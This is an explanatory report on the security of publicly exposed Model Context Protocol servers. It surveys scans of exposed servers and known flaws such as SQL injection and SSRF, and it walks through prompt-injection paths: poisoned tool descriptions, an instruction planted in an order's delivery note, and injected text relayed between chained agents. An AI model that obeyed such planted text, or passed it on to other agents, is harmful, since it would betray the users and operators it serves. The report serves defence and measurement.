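# Prompt injection and data leakage at publicly exposed MCP servers, and the web firewalls built for AI traffic

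## MCP servers, prompt injection and web application firewalls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications reach outside tools and data. A language model by itself only produces text, so if an application needs to look up a parcel or query a company's database, its developer has to write code that does this and returns the result to the model. Before MCP, that usually meant writing a separate connector for every service. With MCP, a shop can run one MCP server, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use the shop's functions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and handed it to a fund of the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main programming kits in their announcement of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).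 By late November Anthropic was citing more than 700 million, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. These figures are evidence of wide use, but they are a poor guide to how many servers exist because an unknown share of the downloads comes from automated software builds.

Thousands of MCP servers answer requests from anyone on the internet. Their operators face ordinary web attacks and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what a language model does. Many operators already use a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects requests coming in to their sites. Vendors now sell versions with detectors that check text a language model will read.

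### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It holds the conversation, passes text to the language model and enforces the user's permissions. The host creates a separate client for each server, and this component communicates only with that server. A server is a program with access to a particular resource, such as a folder of files, a database or another company's web service.

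A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can run. Resources are pieces of data, each with its own address, that the host can read into the conversation. Prompts are templates that a user can pick, for instance from a menu. Tools matter most for security because the protocol's designers meant them to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and run them based on its own judgement of what the user wants.

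One design principle is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the history and sends each server only what it needs. This limits the data a server receives, but not the effect its answer can have once the host passes it to the model.

MCP clients and servers exchange messages in one of two standard ways. With stdio (standard input and output), the host starts the server as a process on the user's own machine, and the two communicate through the operating system. MCP began this way, as a link between one application and one local server (Jaiswal, *MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). With Streamable HTTP, which the maintainers introduced in March 2025, the server runs independently at a web address and accepts each message as an ordinary web request. *Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the current rules.

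Moving from stdio to HTTP lets any machine that can reach the server's address send it messages, not just the program that started it. The maintainers therefore advise anyone running an HTTP server locally to configure it to accept connections only from the same computer. An operator who ignores this advice on a machine with a public address has an exposed server, even if nobody meant to publish it.

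### One harmless tool call

Suppose a shop runs an MCP server with a tool for checking orders, and a customer's AI assistant is connected to it. Before the customer asks anything, the assistant's client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema of the arguments it takes. The host places these definitions in the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it generates a response.

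The customer asks where order 48213 has got to. The model reads the question along with the tool definitions and generates a request to run `get_order_status` with that number. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there should always be a person who can refuse such a call, and the client should show the user the arguments of a call before sending them. Many hosts let the user approve a tool once and then stop asking. The client then sends this message, shown here without the version and identity fields that accompany every request:

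```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order_status",
    "arguments": { "order_number": "48213" }
  }
}
```

The server checks the argument, logs in to the shop's database with its own stored password (the backend credential), fetches the row and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
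    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Shipped 3 November. Delivery note: leave at no. 12."
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context. The model then writes a sentence telling the customer that the parcel is on its way.

Nothing has gone wrong in this exchange, but several of its details matter later. The database authenticated the server's credential but had no information about the customer, so any check that order 48213 belongs to this customer has to happen in the server. The server received a short structured message that a person could also have typed in a command-line program, so its contents didn't show whether a model had produced it. The delivery note, which a customer had once entered in a web form, ended up in the same context as the developer's instructions and the user's question.

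### Who may call: authentication from 2024 to 2026

In the first version of the protocol, authentication (establishing who is calling) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do) were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024), and developers could invent their own schemes. This gap was tolerable while most servers ran on the user's own machine.

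In March 2025, together with Streamable HTTP, the maintainers added an authorization framework for servers that use HTTP. It builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft version of the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. If a client calls a protected server without permission, the server rejects the call. The client then finds the authorization server, which handles logins, and opens a browser window where the user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to every later request as proof of permission. The March specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made the framework optional, and local stdio servers were to take their credentials from the machine's own settings instead.

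Later revisions tightened the framework but kept it optional. Under the June 2025 rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), a client must state which server it wants a token for, and servers must reject tokens meant for others. Otherwise, a dishonest server could use a client's token elsewhere. The November changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists a way for clients to request permissions step by step instead of all at the first login.

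The revision of 28 July 2026 is the fifth release of the specification and the largest. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". If an implementation supports it, the authorization server must implement OAuth 2.1. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported before the release that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", which the published text does not support. The page on Streamable HTTP is a little firmer, saying that servers "SHOULD implement proper authentication for all connections", but "should" in internet standards allows exceptions.

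Every MCP server that uses HTTP must check the `Origin` header, where a browser names the website a request came from. The check stops a malicious website from using a visitor's browser to reach a server on that visitor's machine. It does little against an attacker who writes a script, because a script can leave the header out, and servers are required to refuse a request only if the header is present and invalid.

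A weather service open to anyone therefore conforms to the MCP specification, which is reasonable. An order-lookup server with no login would also meet the authorization page's requirements, although that is hard to reconcile with the tools page's rule that servers must "implement proper access controls". The specification leaves each operator to decide what is proper.

The July revision makes logins more secure on servers that have them. Clients must check the identity of an authorization server when the login response includes it, which prevents an attacker from tricking a client into sending one service's login code to another. They must also keep the credentials of different authorization servers separate. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists these measures and a more basic change, the removal of sessions, which means each request now stands alone. A server that needs to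 keep track of a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier, or handle, which the model includes in its next call. The maintainers advise servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. A server without a login has no identity to check, so anyone who has the handle can use it.

Dhamsania (2026) warned in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may have fallen behind. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026), published in January, offers some evidence of this, as it treats the June 2025 rules as more widely implemented than the November 2025 rules. The same guide notes that the specification does not cover how an MCP server logs in to its backend. An operator can therefore follow every OAuth rule and still give the server a database password that gives access to far more data than any caller should see.

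### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A login controls who can send a request, but it doesn't affect what a language model does with the text it reads. An assistant's developer typically gives the model instructions before the user's first message, such as to help customers with their orders, offer no discounts, and keep other people's details private. Prompt injection is the use of text to make the model depart from these instructions or from what its user asked for.

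In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types a message that gets the shop's assistant to grant a forbidden discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the model reads while working for someone else. If the delivery note in the order record contained a command addressed to AI assistants, and the model obeyed it, it would harm the customer who asked an innocent question. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect injection in which the instructions are in a tool's name, description or schema, so the model reads them before anyone calls the tool.

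Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon, and the person typing usually wants that material. Prompt injection attacks an application and the people who rely on it. An attacker may combine the two, but an injection often doesn't need a jailbreak, because reading an order and sending an email are normal tasks for an assistant. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics, or filtering only for those topics, therefore gives little protection against a planted instruction to email an order history to the wrong address.

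### What a web application firewall does

A web application firewall (WAF) sits between the internet and a web service. It checks each request (the address, the headers and usually the body) against a set of rules. Depending on the result, it allows the request, blocks it, logs it or requires proof that the sender is human. Some WAFs also inspect the replies. Operators like WAFs because they can put one in front of software they did not write and cannot quickly fix.

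SQL injection shows both the use and the limits of a web application firewall (WAF). Programs query most databases in SQL. Suppose the order server builds its query by pasting the caller's order number into the middle of a command. Punctuation then marks where the number stops and the command resumes, so a caller who supplies the right punctuation can end the number early and add commands. A WAF can look for fragments of SQL in a field where only a number belongs, but it will miss some attacks that use unusual wording and block some harmless requests, such as a forum post that asks for help with SQL.

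A better remedy is for the programmer to use a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the order number separately. The database works out the command's structure without using the number, and treats whatever is supplied for the placeholder as a value, including any punctuation. This makes SQL injection through that field impossible, so it no longer matters much whether the WAF detects the attempt.

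Text for a language model has no equivalent of the marked gap. The host joins the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one sequence, and the model computes its next words from all of it. Hosts label the parts, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the contents of a document. But this learned tendency can fail on text unlike that seen in training. An MCP message has separate fields, but the separation is no longer enforced once the host copies their text into the context.

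Strict input formats help in some cases. A field that accepts only five digits, such as an order number, cannot contain a sentence. Delivery notes and support tickets need free text, so an AI firewall adds a detector that estimates whether a passage is an attack. Detection is a second line of defence against SQL injection, which already has a working fix. Because no such fix exists inside the model for prompt injection, limits on what the model can access and do have to contain any attack the detector misses.

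### Three attack paths

The simplest way for an outsider to attack an exposed server is to send it requests directly, without using a language model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* treats an MCP server as a web API, which can have the same flaws as any other and receive requests from any client that can send them. An attacker can list the order server's tools, call them with other people's order numbers, or put hostile input into an argument. The attacker may also be able to use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make the server fetch an address that only the server can reach. The usual web defences apply, including logins, input checks and parameterised queries.

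Content from a server can also attack the caller's model. A malicious operator may write poisoned tool descriptions, or an honest one may pass on text that a stranger wrote, as with the delivery note. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, describes how injected text in a support ticket or a tool response could give an attacker a valid handle. He writes as a practitioner and reports no experiment, and the danger he describes depends on servers skipping the recommended check of the caller's rights. Because the dangerous text reaches the caller in the server's reply, a WAF that inspects only incoming requests will not detect it as it leaves. If the operator is the attacker, the operator's firewall does not protect the caller.

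Lastly, an outsider can attack a model that runs behind a tool. Some tools pass the caller's text to a language model on the server's side, which may have its own tools and backend credentials. For example, a shop might offer a tool that takes a free-text complaint and has a model decide on a refund. The server accepts the complaint as a valid argument of the right type, but the model may treat its text as instructions. This is direct prompt injection through an MCP server, and the potential victim is the operator.

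The French site Developpez describes a related case in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, tested AI agents at organisations including Google, JP Morgan Chase and the security company Rapid7. He aimed his instructions at minor agents, such as a translation module, that had weak filters or none. The minor agent passed the instruction to the next agent, which carried it out because it trusted the sender. With the right wording and target, this led to SSRF. According to the article, the organisations acknowledged the vulnerabilities. The article is a second-hand account of proof-of-concept attacks on agents inside corporate networks, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't indicate how many public MCP servers have a model behind a tool.

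## How many servers are exposed, and to whom

Published counts of exposed MCP servers range from 640 to more than 21,000, and the reported share that need no login ranges from under a quarter to all of them. Some of the spread reflects growth, but much of it arises because people count different things as exposed servers.

Reports on exposed servers often treat five different conditions as one. A server is *reachable* if it answers the protocol's requests from the public internet, even if only to require a login. It *lists its tools to strangers* if it answers `tools/list` for a caller who has not logged in. It *runs tools for strangers* if `tools/call` also works without a login, which a tester can confirm only by calling a tool. It *returns sensitive data* if it replies with data the caller has no right to see. It is *exploitable* if a caller can make it do something its operator never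 intended, such as fetch an address inside the operator's network.

An MCP server that answers strangers may be safe, exploitable or leaking private data, and an outsider who knows only that it answers cannot tell which. A public weather server, for example, lists and runs its tools for anyone because its operator built it for that purpose and forecasts are not secret. It may be entirely safe, or it may be exploitable because its code has a flaw or because strangers can use up the forecasts its operator pays for. An order-lookup server with no login also lists and runs its tools for anyone, but it gives away customers' addresses even if its code has no flaw.

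### What the scans counted

In 2025 the security company Knostic searched for MCP servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, using more than 100 filters for traces of the protocol. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the search found 1,862 servers. His team manually sent 119 of them a `tools/list` request, which asks for a list of the server's tools, and all 119 replied without a login. The team didn't call any of the tools. Goldberg concludes that none of the servers were secure, but a server meant for public use, such as one that provides weather forecasts, would also reply without a login. The search method also partly explains why all 119 replied, because the filters looked for MCP text that Shodan had already recorded, and servers that require a login reveal less of that text.

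Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports that 1,862 servers needed no authentication and that outsiders have "the same access as the AI agent itself". Both claims go beyond what Knostic tested. It checked whether 119 servers required a login, and did not test what outsiders could access on any of them.

Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* describes how another security company, Bitsight, instead picked out web servers with telltale HTTP headers or "mcp" in their names, then tried the handshake (the opening exchange between client and server) at three likely paths. About a year after MCP's release, the team found roughly 1,000 servers that gave a stranger their full list of tools. Cruz calls only these servers "exposed", so his number leaves out any that ask for a login. Some offered tools to delete parts of a computing cluster,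 send WhatsApp messages in bulk or run shell commands (commands to the machine's operating system). Others just let AI applications read public documentation.

Cruz's team also found more than 1,100 addresses that appeared to be honeypots, decoys set up to attract and record attackers. The ones they sampled all gave the same session identifier, had hundreds of open ports and returned no valid data when the team tried to start an MCP connection. If the team had counted each address after its first promising reply, without checking further, Bitsight's total would have more than doubled.

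Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, started looking for MCP on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April and over 21,000 by 6 May. The scan was new and still finding servers that were already online, so the increase doesn't measure how fast MCP is growing. A single machine or organisation can also run several services. The 12,520 services shared 8,758 IP addresses, one of which hosted 177 of them, and 319 services belonged to a single family of local "civic agent" deployments with identical tools.

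Censys asked each service to list what it offered but did not run any of it. About 91% offered at least one tool, while 1,141 services completed the handshake and offered nothing. Censys notes that its scanner could not have listed the tools of a server that implemented OAuth properly. The dataset therefore consists almost entirely of servers that respond to clients without authentication, and it cannot be used to estimate what share of all MCP servers do so.

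Censys then sorted the services by matching their tool names against patterns. Judging by the names alone, 1,056 services appeared to give access to databases and 687 to "system control", which includes running commands and managing processes. Only about 90 services had a tool called `run_command` or something close to it, and Censys warns that even a tool named `shell_exec` may do nothing or may require a token. Sixty-nine services were named "weather". A server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` seemed to be returning API keys on 18 hosts, but none of the keys looked genuine, and Censys thinks it was most likely a honeypot.

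The cloud security company Wiz went further in 2026 by calling tools that looked safe to run and skipping any that write or delete. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that 80% of cloud environments had MCP, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% exposed a sensitive backend. A small share, which Wiz does not quantify, returned temporary cloud credentials through SSRF.

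Wiz's figures are the most useful for distinguishing these conditions. Three in ten exposed servers did not give a stranger the full list of tools, and many of those that returned real data evidently had nothing sensitive behind them. Wiz says that anonymous access is often deliberate and "isn't automatically a risk". However, it does not define a sensitive backend or publish the number of servers it tested, and without that number the 10% has no margin of error. The 10% also can't be applied to Censys's 21,000, because Wiz's exposed servers include those that turn strangers away and Censys's mostly do not. The one-in-six figure counts environments, so a large company with a single forgotten test server counts as having an exposed environment.

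### How many ask for a login

To measure the share of servers with no login, a scan must also count the servers that refuse it access. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from the search engines Shodan and FOFA. They sent each address a handshake and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the confirmed servers, 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or API key that the operator hands out in advance.

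The team also checked a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, with over 5,000 records. The team does not say how many servers it checked, so the share with sensitive data cannot be calculated.

Zhou and colleagues examined the servers that advertised OAuth with automatic registration of new clients and found that 32 required no authentication. They could test the login process of 119 others from start to finish, and every one had at least one flaw. (Knostic's sample also had 119 servers, by coincidence.) Because these tests were possible only on servers that let an outsider register, the 119 may not be typical of the 2,428 that used OAuth.

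Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, reports in *Exposed by Design* that 380 of the 414 MCP servers he tested, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. He ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, taking candidates from eleven sources that included certificate logs, software registries, MCP directories and scan engines. He confirmed 640 distinct servers and ran automated security tests on 414 of them, which found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

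A server without OAuth may still require another credential, such as an API key or a fixed token. In his third run, Padilla separately counted the servers that let a caller run tools with no credential of any kind, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Yet his discussion calls the 91.8% a "rate of unauthenticated servers". This is partly defensible because some of the tokens he came across were empty or easy to guess, so the share of servers with no effective protection must be somewhat above 23%. He doesn't say how many such tokens he found, so we can't tell how far above.

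Padilla's 91.8% also depends on which servers he tested. He excluded those that returned an authentication error at the first handshake, as a server that enforces OAuth on every request does. This removed many of the servers that use OAuth from his sample, which may be why he found OAuth on 8% of servers while Zhou and colleagues found it on 30%.

The newest figure dates from 2 December 2026 and comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a personal blog post that draws on monitoring data from an MCP directory. The table lists it with the other figures.

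| Source | Servers | Share with no authentication | How the servers were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 119 | 100% | Traces of MCP in Shodan |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | 41% | Two scan engines, then a handshake |
| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 | 23% | Eleven sources, then a handshake |
| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% | Remote servers in a directory |

These numbers do not form a trend. Operators list a server in a directory because they want people to find it, so more of those servers may be open on purpose. The gap between 41% and 23% may exist because the teams tested different things. Padilla's column counts servers that let a stranger run a tool, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe a handshake and no routine test calls. Some servers show their tools to anyone but require a credential to run them, which would also help explain the drop from 70% to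 42% in Wiz's results. Zhou and colleagues have the largest sample with a published method, and their 41% is the best available estimate of how many servers ask for no login, though it does not measure how many are dangerous.

### One number in two places

Padilla also reports 687 "tool instances" that offer shell command execution without authentication. Three months earlier, Censys had reported 687 system-control services. The two numbers should be unrelated, because Censys counted services among 12,520 and Padilla counted individual tools on 640 servers. He gives no breakdown or source for his figure, although he cites Censys for the total of 21,000.

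The number is also hard to reconcile with Padilla's other results. If 23% of his 640 servers needed no credential, that makes about 146 servers, and each would need nearly five shell tools to reach 687. Censys's services averaged 6.5 tools, resources and prompts combined. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error looks more likely. Without a breakdown from Padilla, it is safer to use 687 only as Censys's number, for services whose tool names suggest control of the system. Neither source shows that a stranger could run commands on 687 machines.

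### Which version the servers run

Censys and Wiz also disagree about which protocol version exposed servers use. Censys found 89.4% using the March 2025 version and 8.3% using the original from November 2024. Wiz found nearly all of them using the original, which had no authentication, and says this is part of the reason they have no login.

Both companies may have recorded the version that their own scanners requested. The client starts the handshake by naming a protocol version. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) requires a server to reply with the same version if it supports it, and with a different one otherwise. A server that supports both the original and the March 2025 versions will therefore report whichever one the scanner requests.

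Neither company has published its request, so this explanation is an inference, but scanners do request different versions. Cruz's published request specifies the original version, and Censys's smaller numbers are consistent with a scanner that requested the March 2025 version. The 8.3% would be servers too old to support that version, and the 1.7% that reported a later one would be servers that no longer support it. If this explanation is right, Wiz has shown that nearly all the servers still accept the original version. That does not show that their operators failed to update, and it does not explain the missing logins.

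Scans will have to change because the July 2026 revision removes the opening handshake and includes the protocol version in every request. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls implementations that rely on the handshake "legacy" and those that support both methods "dual-era". A scanner that still opens with a handshake may miss servers that support only the new method, which may be why if the next counts fall.

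### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer as MCP servers three days later. His totals imply that turnover was at least as high before then, because at most 61 of the 140 servers in his second run can have reappeared in the third. He attributes the losses to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and laptops that go on and offline. This is plausible, but a server that was briefly overloaded, had moved to a new address or had begun to block his scanner would also count as gone.

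Servers that Padilla rated critical lasted longer. Only 9 of 41 had disappeared after three days, against 184 of the other 423. He suggests that owners keep these servers running because they support real work. The critical group is small and the rating is his own, but if the pattern holds, high turnover offers little reassurance, because the most dangerous servers are the most likely to stay up.

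Directories, in contrast, list some servers that no longer exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that OX Security analysed 15,465 MCP servers listed in three public registries. The listings led to 5,095 distinct hostnames, over 2% of which no longer resolved to any address. Some of those names were for sale, so a stranger could buy one and answer in place of the original server. OX counted listings, so its total cannot be added to or compared with the number of servers that answer.

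### Who is looking for them

These servers are easy to find. Wiz notes that they all use the same protocol, so one generic program can query any of them and get a machine-readable description of its tools. Evidence from honeypots and server logs suggests that outsiders also find addresses that operators have not advertised, although operators sometimes assume they won't.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, set up three kinds of MCP honeypot in 2025. One had no login, one required an API key, and one posed as a developer's server whose key had leaked. Strangers found all of them within days. After that, GreyNoise saw only the kind of probes that reach any machine on the internet, and no attacks written for MCP. It concluded that people were noticing MCP servers but not yet targeting them.

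By the following summer, scanners were sending MCP messages to machines that didn't use the protocol. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs for the SANS Internet Storm Center. The logs came from a small web host that served a WordPress site and a few others but ran no MCP server. MCP handshakes came from 49 IP addresses, more than sent any other kind of probe in the logs. Each handshake was valid and requested the March 2025 version of the protocol. Scanners also requested the files in which AI coding assistants keep their settings and passwords, often checking whether a file existed before downloading it.

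Santander Pelaez takes the 49 addresses as proof that this was not the work of one researcher, but one organisation can scan from many addresses. Bitsight and Padilla also sent valid handshakes in their own research, so some of the 49 may well have belonged to companies compiling statistics like those above. The requests for password files are harder to explain that way. The study covered only one host, so it cannot show how common such probes are, although nothing about this host would have singled it out.

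Criminals were already making money from other exposed AI services. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on honeypots that imitated AI infrastructure. They describe an organised operation that finds unprotected language models and sells access to them. They treat MCP reconnaissance as a separate campaign, so the 35,000 sessions are not a count of attacks on MCP servers.

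GreyNoise's finding from late 2025 that nobody was specifically attacking MCP servers is out of date. In August 2026, Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reported that attackers were exploiting internet-facing MCP servers to run their own code on them, using tools adapted to the particular software they were attacking. GreyNoise and Wiz ran different decoys, so comparing their results does not show how fast attacks grew.

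## Software flaws reached through tool calls

An attacker who wants to run code on an exposed MCP server or read its database often doesn't need AI. A script can send a `tools/call` request that makes the server's code do something its author never intended. Many of the flaws are older than language models, and a flaw belongs in this group if the attack would work with no language model present. PortSwigger gives the example of a server that hides a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. A person who guesses the tool's name can call it, though an assistant is unlikely to call a tool missing from its list.

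An attacker can sometimes reach the same flaw indirectly, by getting an assistant to make the harmful call. Fixing the server's code blocks both routes.

### SQL injection and Akamai's review

In SQL injection, an argument that should be a plain value becomes part of a database command. Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, has an MCP server that verifies each caller's token, assigns a clearance level and inspects every query before running it. Akamai, a company that sells web security services, found a gap in these checks in 2025.

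The function that runs queries takes five arguments, including the query and the database name. The server put the name in front of the query to form the final command without checking it, so a caller could supply SQL in place of the name. The query inspector examined only the first part of the text, so it could miss the injected SQL. Parameterised queries would not have been enough to prevent this, because databases generally accept placeholders for values but not for database names. The server needed to check the name against a list of permitted ones. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control a client with access to the server. Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the problem.

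Akamai found the Doris flaw while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-assisted tool. Akamai also reports vulnerabilities in two other servers, but neither involves a value being run as a command.

The first is StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database. StarTree designed it to accept SQL from callers, but when an operator turned on HTTP, the server accepted connections from any machine that could reach it and required no login. It checked only that a query began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, so a stranger could read any table. The missing login check has the maximum severity score of 10.0, and Akamai warns of "a full remote takeover of the database", although the queries it describes only read data. StarTree added OAuth as an option two weeks after Akamai contacted it.

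Alibaba's server for its RDS database service has a tool that searches descriptions of database tables. Anyone who can reach the server can run this tool without logging in, and the results may include table names and structures. Alibaba called the issue "not applicable" and decided not to fix it. Akamai lists all versions as affected.

Akamai calls these three servers representative of a broader problem. Three in 300 is weak support for that, and Akamai doesn't say what it found in the others. Flaws in sample code are a better reason for concern, because developers copy it. Trend Micro found a SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for the SQLite database. The project had been archived since May 2025 and no patch was planned, so developers who had copied the code had to fix it themselves. Datadog Security Labs found that the reference server for PostgreSQL would run arbitrary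 SQL statements, and advised against using it with any database that callers should not be able to write to.

### Shell commands and file paths

Command injection works like SQL injection, with the operating system in place of the database. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in bytebot, a popular program that lets AI models operate a desktop computer. One of its 16 tools writes a file to a location the caller names. The server pastes that location into a command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets operating-system commands. Because the server doesn't check the location or mark where it ends, a caller can add other commands, which run with administrator rights inside bytebot's container (an isolated environment on the machine).

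The usual fix, similar to a parameterised query, is for the server to run the program directly and pass the location as a separate argument, so no shell interprets the text. Sun and colleagues prefer this to checking the input because it removes the vulnerability altogether.

In path traversal, an argument leads the server to a file outside the folder it was supposed to use. The lanhu-mcp server, which handles project messages, takes a project number from a web address that the caller provides and puts it into a file path without checking that it is a number. A caller can therefore direct the server to another folder. Accepting only digits would have prevented this. A server that has to accept file names can work out the complete path, following any links, and refuse it if it falls outside the permitted folder. This check has to come after all changes to the path, because a later change could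 lead outside the folder again.

Sun and colleagues built a program to find such flaws. It traces each tool argument through a server's source code and raises an alert if the argument can reach a dangerous function, such as one that starts a shell, without an adequate check. It then runs the server and has an AI agent try to trigger the flaw, revising the request after each failure. The team counted a flaw as confirmed only if the attack had an observable effect. They confirmed 106 previously unknown command injection, path traversal and SSRF vulnerabilities across 39,884 open-source projects. By the time they wrote the paper, 67 of the vulnerabilities had entries in the public CVE catalogue.

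These flaws pass the no-model test, even though Sun and colleagues confirmed them through an AI agent. The model was often an obstacle. In one command injection case, it kept neutralising the hostile characters, and the program had to reword its request several times before they reached the server intact. Someone who sends the tool call directly doesn't have this problem. The team studied published code and assumed that servers work behind an AI application, so we cannot infer from the 106 flaws how many servers on the public internet are vulnerable.

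### Server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) usually starts with a tool that fetches web addresses for its callers without checking the destination. A server inside the operator's network may reach databases and administration pages that outsiders cannot. On rented cloud machines, one tempting target is the metadata service, an internal address that can give programs on the machine temporary credentials.

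Five organisations have fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported them, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 6 October 2026). The organisations are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin's attacks through chains of AI agents also ended in SSRF.

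JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only addresses on approved domains, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw was not in the original.

Google's case is harder to guard against, because its software did clean up the caller's input. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects, which send a visitor to another address, without checking where they led. A caller could supply a crafted path on a permitted site and get the server redirected to an internal machine. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Its fix adds lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a domain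 name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one during the fetch.

Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin, but the details of the other fixes come largely from his own account. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings. In May he predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that unrelated teams make the same mistake, but he was looking for this flaw, and five cases are not enough to estimate how common it is.

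Mohiuddin also considers the specification a cause. In June he submitted an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the organisation behind many internet standards. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) states that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". This is overstated, because the specification requires servers to check the `Origin` header and implement access controls. But a developer who follows both rules can still write a tool that fetches any address it receives.

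SSRF can be one step in a larger attack. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a TROOPERS talk abstract, describes critical flaws in an Atlassian MCP server with more than four million downloads. An attacker with network access to the server could make it send requests, control its files and eventually run code. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, which examines a chain of flaws in mcp-atlassian, recommends segmenting the network as well as checking request destinations. Segmentation limits what a forged request can reach if the check fails.

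### How common the flaws are

Sun and colleagues found about one confirmed vulnerability per 376 projects. The true rate must be higher, because their program does not check for SQL injection and cannot fully test servers that depend on unavailable outside services. It also missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, or 7.7%. This miss rate is probably too low, because the program had originally discovered 67 of the 130 itself. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, a miss rate of about 16%.

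Two existing scanners did much worse on the same 130 servers, missing 64% and 73%. The second, made by Cisco, judged servers largely by their tool descriptions, which may show that a tool writes files but won't show that its code passes the file's location to a shell.

Padilla tested running servers instead of source code. His software flagged 38 of 414 servers for command injection (in which he includes SQL injection), 29 for SSRF and 24 for manipulated resource addresses, including path traversal. The flags are unconfirmed because the software relies on clues such as slow responses and unusual error messages, and Padilla asks readers to treat the counts as estimates.

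After checking the stronger signals by hand, Padilla filed 68 reportable vulnerabilities of all kinds, including prompt injection. The three groups above alone total 91 flags, but a server can have several flags and one report can cover a package that runs on several servers, so the difference does not measure false alarms. The better count of confirmed flaws is still 68. When Padilla wrote, 19 of the reports were public and 49 were under embargo, so outsiders could check only a minority.

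The 68 do not include the 687 shell tools in his paper. Sun and colleagues left tools that run commands by design out of their study. Such tools have no injection flaw, even if they are dangerous without a login.

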